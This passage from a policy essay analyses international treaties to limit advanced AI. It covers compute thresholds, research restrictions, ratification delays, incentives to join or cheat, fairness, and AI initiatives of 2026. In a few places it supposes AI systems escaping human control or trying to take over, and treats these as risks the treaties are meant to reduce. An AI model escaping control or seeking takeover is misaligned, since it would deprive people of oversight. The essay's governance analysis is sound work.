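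Enforcement is a more serious problem. A few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to neural networks without anyone noticing, as Scher and colleagues admit. Governments may also refuse to open secret research programmes to inspectors. Barnett points out that this is a problem even if no such programmes exist, because rivals cannot confirm their absence.

Governments could also abuse these powers. A state that tracks its researchers and punishes them for publishing could use the same methods against its critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a reasonable reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it doesn't protect scientists from being jailed on a pretext. Scher and colleagues also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers and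 oversight by several countries.

American nuclear law shows that a restriction can last for decades without its legality being settled. Since 1946 the law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case, so the Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech.

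### Does better research need more chips?

If researchers need thousands of chips to invent better algorithms, limits on chips would slow that research without any ban on ideas, but the evidence on whether they need that many is mixed.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used in the research behind each one. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or under a limit equal to the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips of the time. Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft would leave uninspected, could do the same computation in under two hours.

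These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the research used more computation than they show, but researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully. The computation behind new methods has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, Barnett expects the median improvement that needs real training runs to take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028, which is the level above which MIRI would ban training. A limit on chips could therefore slow research more in the future than it would have in the past.

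Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress substantially, because the most important methods give their full benefit only in large training runs. Inventing the transformer took little compute, but its advantage over the older design grew to an estimated 350 times at the scale of 2023 training runs. A limit on chips might have kept researchers from seeing how good the transformer was, though it would not have stopped anyone from inventing it.

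An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough training compute to exploit them. In that case a ceiling on training compute would eventually stop capability from rising, however good the research became. A research ban would then be unnecessary, but nobody has shown that AI works this way.

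Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI companies can replace compute with researchers. Simplified, their equation is

ln(K / H) = constant + σ ln(w / p)

where K is the compute a company uses for research, H its number of staff, w their wage and p the price of compute. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other buys much more compute per employee, which gives a high σ. Above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing chips. Below 1, the shortage of chips holds back research however many people work on it.

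Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. But experiments may need to grow as frontier models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, so it would be unwise to base a treaty on either estimate.

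Even the second estimate is only partly reassuring. In that model, a company needs more compute for research because its largest AI models keep growing. A treaty that capped the size of training runs would also keep the experiments small, so the same chips could run more of them. Limits on chips would probably slow algorithmic progress, but I would not expect them to make restrictions on research unnecessary.

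### Four ways to keep a treaty up to date

The simplest method is to name the states that must join and keep the list fixed, as Kyoto did with its industrialised countries. But a list of the 20 or so economies that could pay for a billion-dollar capability today would omit about 120 others that could pay for it in three years.

Negotiators could instead write the formula into the treaty, so that the threshold falls on schedule without a vote. Governments would know years ahead when they would have to join. But the treaty would have to state r, and even a small mistake in r would make the threshold more inaccurate every year. If the treaty assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year when the true figure was tenfold, its threshold after three years would be $13 billion, 37 times too high.

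Updating r from new measurements would help, if researchers could agree on how to measure it. Gundlach and colleagues show that the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. They consider a series of modern models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' algorithmic advantage grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the old LSTM design, but does not grow at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A government that disliked the official figure could therefore easily find an expert to defend a different one.

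A third approach is to let a technical body revise the thresholds. In MIRI's draft, this body can propose changes to the limits on training compute, the size at which a chip cluster needs inspection and the boundaries of restricted research, subject to the American and Chinese vetoes. If waiting would be dangerous, the body's director can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Article XIII lets the body test models from permitted training runs to see whether a given amount of compute is producing more capable models than before. All parties meet every three years to review the treaty, though Scher and colleagues say this interval may need to be shorter.

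The emergency power is fast enough because, at a threefold decline per year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by only about 9 per cent in thirty days. Over three years it falls 27-fold, so the treaty could not rely on the review conferences alone.

The veto is the weak point, because requiring consensus makes the rules as hard to tighten as to relax. Scher and colleagues value the requirement because it makes the rules hard to relax. But if the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^22 in 4.2 years just to keep models at the same level. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that the limits fall by a set amount each year unless the Council agrees to hold them, and a veto would keep them falling.

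Miotti's draft relies more on meetings. Article III requires the parties to review the upper compute limit at least once a year, and recognises that dangerous AI will need less compute over time. Under Article VI, an international agency would adjust the limits, but the parties would first have to negotiate the agency's creation. Until then, any change to the limits would depend on the yearly conference, and Article III does not specify how the conference would make decisions. Yearly reviews suit the pace of AI better than MIRI's three-year ones, but they would not help if the conference could not agree.

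None of these bodies can add a state to the treaty without its consent. The remaining approach avoids this problem by having every state join at the start, with duties that take effect later. Once a state's chips passed a limit, inspections would begin without another ratification, as under the small quantities protocol. The limit would still have to fall as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, a limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need to drop to about 110 after two years.

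### Why waiting for states to cross the line does not work

Ratification is slow compared with the fall in costs. The table shows how long five treaties took to enter into force after they were adopted or opened for signature, and what a $1 trillion income threshold would have to change to after the same delay.

| Treaty | Time to enter into force | Threshold at the standard rate | Threshold with hardware progress alone |
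|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 11 months | $270 billion | $730 billion |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months | $155 billion | $640 billion |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | $89 billion | $560 billion |
| START I | 3 years 4 months | $8 billion | $320 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | 7 years 2 months | $32 million | $85 billion |

START I, the 1991 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cut their nuclear arsenals, needed far fewer ratifications than an AI treaty would. If an AI treaty took as long as the Kyoto Protocol to take effect, the threshold would by then have fallen below the economic output of Tuvalu, one of the world's smallest economies.

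Negotiators therefore have to recruit states before those states can build anything dangerous. If ratification takes L years, the states to approach at time t are those with economies above

T0 / r^(t + L)

If the delay L is two years and costs fall at the standard rate, the treaty should start with every state whose economy exceeds $56 billion, which is about 90 states. If the delay is as long as START I's, the treaty should start with roughly 150, and it would be simpler to invite every state.

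Frightened governments might act faster than these examples suggest, and Article 25 of the Vienna Convention lets states apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. But some delay would remain, because a new member also needs time to pass laws and train officials.

Negotiators would have much more time if costs were falling only because of better hardware. Even at 1.5 times a year, the rate of hardware improvement given in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a two-year delay would lower the threshold only to about $440 billion. It might then be workable to add states as their economies crossed the threshold. The best way to design membership therefore depends partly on whether the treaty can slow algorithmic research.

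### When small groups can build it too

Costs would keep falling after every state could afford the capability. At the standard rate, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in 4.8 years and $10,000 in eight, if computation were the only expense. With hardware progress alone, it would take about 33 years to reach $10,000. Well before the cost fell that far, companies and private groups could afford it, and governments would have to look for dangerous projects among their own residents. Universal membership would no longer be enough, but it would still be necessary because a group could otherwise move to a country outside the treaty.

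The searches would become very intrusive. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to its draft treaty, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most home computers. Sixteen H100s therefore match roughly 50 to 160 home computers. Better distributed training methods could let people combine small clusters in different places. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of uninspected clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but warns that a competent adversary might evade the traffic monitoring.

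*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseeing ever-smaller developers would be impractical and undesirable. It calls for governments to put more effort into adaptation, meaning reducing the harm that a capability does once people have it. It compares this with climate policy, where some money goes on cutting emissions and some on sea walls and other protection. By one estimate it cites, adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance.

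They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Against a terrorist who uses AI to attack a power grid, avoidance means making the attack harder to attempt or more likely to be punished, for example through agreements between countries to bring attackers to justice. Defence means stopping an attempt from succeeding, perhaps with AI that detects intrusions. Remedy means limiting the damage after a successful attack, with spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

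Many adaptation measures work no matter who built the AI or whether their government joined a treaty. Spare transformers at a substation help against an attacker from any country. Adaptation can also leave people free to use AI for good purposes. By contrast, a rule that stops a model from discussing viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders students and doctors.

Scher and colleagues support such defences but do not think they are enough. Some technologies favour the attacker, and they give biological weapons as a possible example. Others may favour the defender eventually but not at first. For example, it may be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could learn to attack them before people finish securing them. Superintelligence might also create weapons that nobody has thought of, and Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one would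 be too difficult to defend against.

This reply is strongest for engineered diseases and for AI that escapes human control, where a single failure could cause a catastrophe. It is weaker for cyberattacks, since Scher and colleagues accept that defenders could eventually win. Bernardi and colleagues' example of loss of control is a society that gradually hands its decisions to AI, and measures against that would not necessarily stop a system that was trying to take over.

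The two approaches conflict less than this argument suggests, because Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI. Controls can also provide the time that adaptation needs. If restrictions on research cut algorithmic progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5, the cost of a billion-dollar capability would take about nine years instead of five to fall to $1 million. Governments could use the extra four years to protect power grids, secure software and prepare for epidemics, even if the restrictions eventually failed.

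## Why would states on either side of the line agree to join?

A treaty against misuse or loss of control will eventually need nearly every state to join, and nobody can force them to. A government can stay out and build the restricted AI openly, or join and build it in secret. Falling costs make both options more tempting.

### What a government has to weigh

Suppose a restricted capability is worth V to a state and costs C to build. If the state stays out and builds it, members impose sanctions and withhold chips and trade, which costs the state S. The project also carries some risk of disaster, and H is the harm the state expects to suffer itself. Staying out is then worth

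V − C − S − H

A state that joins and obeys receives A, meaning whatever the members share with it, and pays M for inspections and other duties. It ends up with A − M. A state that joins and cheats keeps those benefits and gains the capability as well, but inspectors catch it with probability q and impose a penalty F. Cheating is worth

A − M + V − C − H − qF

Honest membership is the best of the three only if both of these hold:

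A − M + S + H > V − C

qF + H > V − C

Falling costs raise V − C, the net value of building, which makes both conditions harder to meet. In the table, a capability is worth $1.25 billion to a state, its cost falls at the standard rate, and H is left out for now.

| Years from now | Cost of building | Net value of building | Penalty needed if inspectors catch half of all cheats | Penalty needed if they catch a tenth |
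|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $250 million | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 1 | $236 million | $1.01 billion | $2.0 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $56 million | $1.19 billion | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| 3 | $13 million | $1.24 billion | $2.5 billion | $12 billion |

Most of the increase comes in the first year. After that, the capability is so cheap that further savings hardly matter, and the net value can never exceed $1.25 billion. This caps the inducement any one state needs, although each year more states need one. Deterring cheats is harder, because q also falls as smaller clusters become sufficient.

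Fear of disaster can outweigh all of this. Suppose a state with a yearly output of $500 billion thinks its own project would add a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing two years' output. H, the state's own expected loss, is then $1 billion. If the state thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000, H is only $100 million and hardly affects the decision after the first year. H also excludes harm to other countries, which would bear more than 99 per cent of the loss from a global disaster, since this state has only about 0.4 per cent of the world's output.

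A state that cannot yet afford to build advanced AI gives up nothing today by joining, so there is good reason to approach it early. But its government may expect to want advanced AI later, and leaving the treaty would be hard. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that withdraws must spend twelve months helping to neutralise its chip clusters, and members can still act against it if it then pursues superintelligence.

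### Why small coalitions can unravel

In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett asked which environmental treaties could survive with no authority to enforce them. He called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In a simple version of the theory, all states are alike. Each state that restrains itself loses c and brings a benefit b to every state, including those outside the treaty. The self-enforcing treaty then has k members, where k is c / b rounded up to a whole number.

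Let c, the net value of building, be $250 million, as in the table, and let b, the benefit each state gets from each member's restraint, be $100 million. Three states can sustain a treaty, because each receives $300 million in benefits and forgoes $250 million. If one left, the other two would be losing money and would leave too, so the first would gain nothing by leaving. If a fourth state joins, any member can leave and still receive $300 million in benefits without forgoing anything, because the remaining three will carry on. That is more than the $150 million it would net by staying. If twenty states could build the capability, each would be $1.75 billion better off with all twenty in the treaty, but in this model they would not all join.

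As the capability gets cheaper, c rises. After one year the self-enforcing treaty has 11 members instead of three, and after three years it has 13. A core coalition that benefits its founders today can stop benefiting them unless it grows. A year from now, the original three would each be losing more than $700 million if nobody had joined them.

The model is crude. Real states differ enormously, and other states benefit far more from restraint by the United States or China than from restraint by Bulgaria. Governments also deal with one another repeatedly and can punish a free rider in other ways. Still, the theory accounts for a familiar pattern in which treaties that require a lot attract few members and treaties with nearly universal membership require little.

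### When one careless state is enough

Barrett's model assumes that each state's restraint adds a little to everyone's safety, but some dangers don't work this way. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, another economist, described an island whose residents each maintain a stretch of the dike around it. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so the worst-kept stretch determines how safe everyone is. Economists call this kind of protection a weakest-link public good.

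If unsafe AI built in one state would harm that state along with all the others, no state could gain by neglecting safeguards while the others maintained theirs. Each would do its part if the others seemed likely to do theirs. The usual obstacles to this kind of cooperation are distrust and poverty, and rich states have a selfish reason to help poor ones pay for their share. Smallpox eradication had this structure, since the virus could return from any country where it survived. Foreign donors paid about a third of the final campaign's cost of roughly $300 million.

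Loss of control over AI fits this model best. If each capable state has a 1 per cent chance of letting a dangerous system escape, the chance that none does is 82 per cent with 20 such states and 24 per cent with 140. But this gives a government a reason to join only if it believes an escape would hurt it. A government that expects to control its own superintelligence sees building one as an opportunity rather than a danger, and its temptation to build is as strong as in Barrett's model.

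A state must also know roughly where the danger begins. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with groups of volunteers who could pay to avert a shared loss. When the groups knew how much they had to contribute, most of them averted it. When the required amount was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that a slightly smaller contribution would be enough. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less. This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Better research on that question might help a treaty as much as better inspections would.

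Barrett's model fits some kinds of misuse better than others. It fits cyberattacks fairly well, because every extra source of hacking tools adds somewhat to their number. A published AI model that helps people make a pandemic virus is a weakest-link problem, because one release anywhere supplies everyone. Competition for military advantage fits neither pattern, because it involves a few rivals, each of which can retaliate if another breaks an agreement.

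### How members can change the choice

A treaty can change states' incentives to join, as the Montreal Protocol did. Its parties banned imports of CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later of products containing them, so every new member shrank the market left to outsiders. In 1990 the parties also agreed to set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. China and India, which had held back until there was money, joined in 1991 and 1992 respectively. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion of spending.

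MIRI proposes similar measures for AI. Members would share access to their supervised computing clusters for useful applications, and would ban imports of AI services developed in countries outside the treaty. The import bans would also protect companies inside the treaty. Without them, these companies might lose business to rivals that spend less on safety, and then lobby their own governments to leave. If a state that already had many chips could not be persuaded to join, members could impose sanctions and visa bans.

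Besides raising A, access to computing lowers V, because a state that can cheaply use good AI for its hospitals and factories has less reason to own a frontier model. Its remaining reasons are the things renting cannot provide, such as secrecy, military use and safety from being cut off. Access will therefore persuade a government that wants economic growth much more easily than one that wants a weapon.

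MIRI gives North Korea as an example of how the world can treat a state that acquires dangerous technology. The sanctions were severe, but North Korea's leaders accepted them and kept their bombs. Most countries depend heavily on trade with the United States or China, so sanctions would hurt them much more relative to what they could gain from the technology. If neither of those two joins the treaty, though, its members will have little to withhold from anyone.

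MIRI expects the founders to pay for most of the early monitoring, when there are many outsiders to watch, so that smaller states can join cheaply later. This helps recruitment but also rewards states for waiting, which is dangerous when compute costs fall by three-quarters in a year. Founders could offset this incentive by guaranteeing early members a larger share of the computing.

### The fairness objection

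Indian officials have called the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division of states into two classes "nuclear apartheid". In Article VI, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament in good faith. More than half a century later, about 12,000 nuclear warheads remain. Many non-nuclear states lost patience and in 2017 adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined it.

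An AI treaty could repeat this. A rule based on present capability could leave the United States and China with the best models, the chips and the companies that profit from them. A country too poor to build advanced AI in 2026 would lose the chance just as it became affordable. If the treaty had exempted that country at first, the country would also later have to follow rules that other governments had written.

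This objection is strong against Forethought's plan, in which one coalition would develop AGI while everyone else stopped. It is weaker against MIRI's halt, which would also stop the United States and China, so no country would keep a right to go further. But even under the halt, those two countries, as founders, would each have a veto and would start with far more chips than anyone else.

The objection also matters in practice, because governments that regard a treaty as unjust have less reason to join and more reason to cheat. Many already feel excluded. A United Nations advisory body reported in 2024 that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. One of the seven was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of rich democracies, which other countries could not have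 joined, but membership restrictions like that don't explain why 118 countries took part in none.

Governments in the Global South have mostly asked for access, and some have asked for controls as well. China proposed a resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states co-sponsored and the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in July 2024. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), in which leaders ask for mandatory testing "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI" and for countries in every region to have the expertise to evaluate models. These governments seem willing to accept some limits, but a treaty consisting only of limits would disappoint them.

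### Can a treaty meet the objection?

Paying poor states' costs is the easiest remedy but the least adequate one. Their fees for the inspectorate would be tiny anyway, so the expense was never their main grievance.

A treaty could offer its members supervised access to computing, much as Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every party's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Members might worry that whoever controls the computers could switch them off during a dispute. Nuclear diplomats had the same worry about reactor fuel, and the International Atomic Energy Agency now keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their supply for political reasons. An AI treaty could place a reserve of chips under an international agency, in a country that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. This reserve would have to be fairly large to reassure members,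 whereas the one in Kazakhstan holds only about enough fuel for one large reactor.

Letting every state join at the start and vote on the limits that would later apply to it would answer the complaint about rules written by others. But a vote among 193 governments would be slow. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise by letting its parties tighten deadlines with a two-thirds vote. That vote must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, so neither group can impose a schedule on the other. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to set the yearly reductions in the compute limit and leave emergencies to a small council.

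None of these remedies gives a country the standing of a leading AI power, so they may not be enough for a government that wants that standing, as India's did with nuclear weapons.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments launched several AI initiatives in the second half of 2026, but none caps training compute or stops anyone from building a more capable model.

| Initiative | Who is in | Who is out | Does it limit AI development? |
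|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July | 29 founders, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan | United States | No; it promotes access, standards and open-source AI |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | 20 countries at launch and the European Commission | United States, China | No; it asks for mandatory testing before release |
| Paris Declaration, November | Governments including Canada, France and the Netherlands, with AI companies | United States, China | No; it sets up shared evaluation |
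| San Francisco Declaration, November | United States and nine partners | China, Taiwan | No; it protects supply chains |
| Manchester Compact, proposed in November | Nobody yet; Britain will take it to the G20 | Not settled | Not as proposed |

China initiated the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founders, including ten African and twelve Asian countries, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, had signed by the end of the month (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). The organisation will harmonise technical standards and support open-source AI, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the telecommunications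 body RCC. Many of these states want free models because they can't afford to train their own, but a treaty against misuse would have to restrict some of those releases.

Finland and Norway led the September call, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after its launch. The call comes closest to a treaty in its proposal that United Nations members explore an institution that could verify compliance and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The leaders leave open what the states would do once they had convened. The same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

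The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies that signed the Paris Declaration, though the US government did not sign. The companies accepted independent evaluation and strict compliance with the safety standards of national authorities. American authorities could therefore decide how much the promise requires of these three companies in the United States.

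The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Pax Silica had grown from seven countries in December 2025 to 25 by August, according to ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. The United States signed the declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain (Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026)). They agreed to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure, and proposed five working groups. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, points out that the declaration creates no common list of controlled goods and no binding limits on exports to China. It also cites a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission expected to sign within days.

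With the Netherlands, this group would include most of the chip suppliers that a core coalition needs, though not Taiwan. But its members want to build AI faster and more securely, and they could restrain outsiders without agreeing to restrain themselves. To outsiders, this looks much like the unfairness that the fairness objection describes. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group "an exclusive small circle". India evidently expects to gain more inside the group than outside it.

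Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November, ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check them, and AI must stay out of the hands of bad actors. The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and India, and African states have a seat through the African Union, but Taiwan and the UAE are not members. A serious version of the first guardrail could forbid systems that nobody knows how to control, but Burnham has not proposed a ban.

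The United States and China have made some progress on their own. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). When they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Their joint declaration with Russia that day covered nuclear risks, oil and the International Criminal Court but did not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

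The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Military rivalry is the area where two states can most plausibly reach an agreement without waiting for others. But neither state gives up much by making this promise, and it would be very hard for either to check that the other is keeping it.
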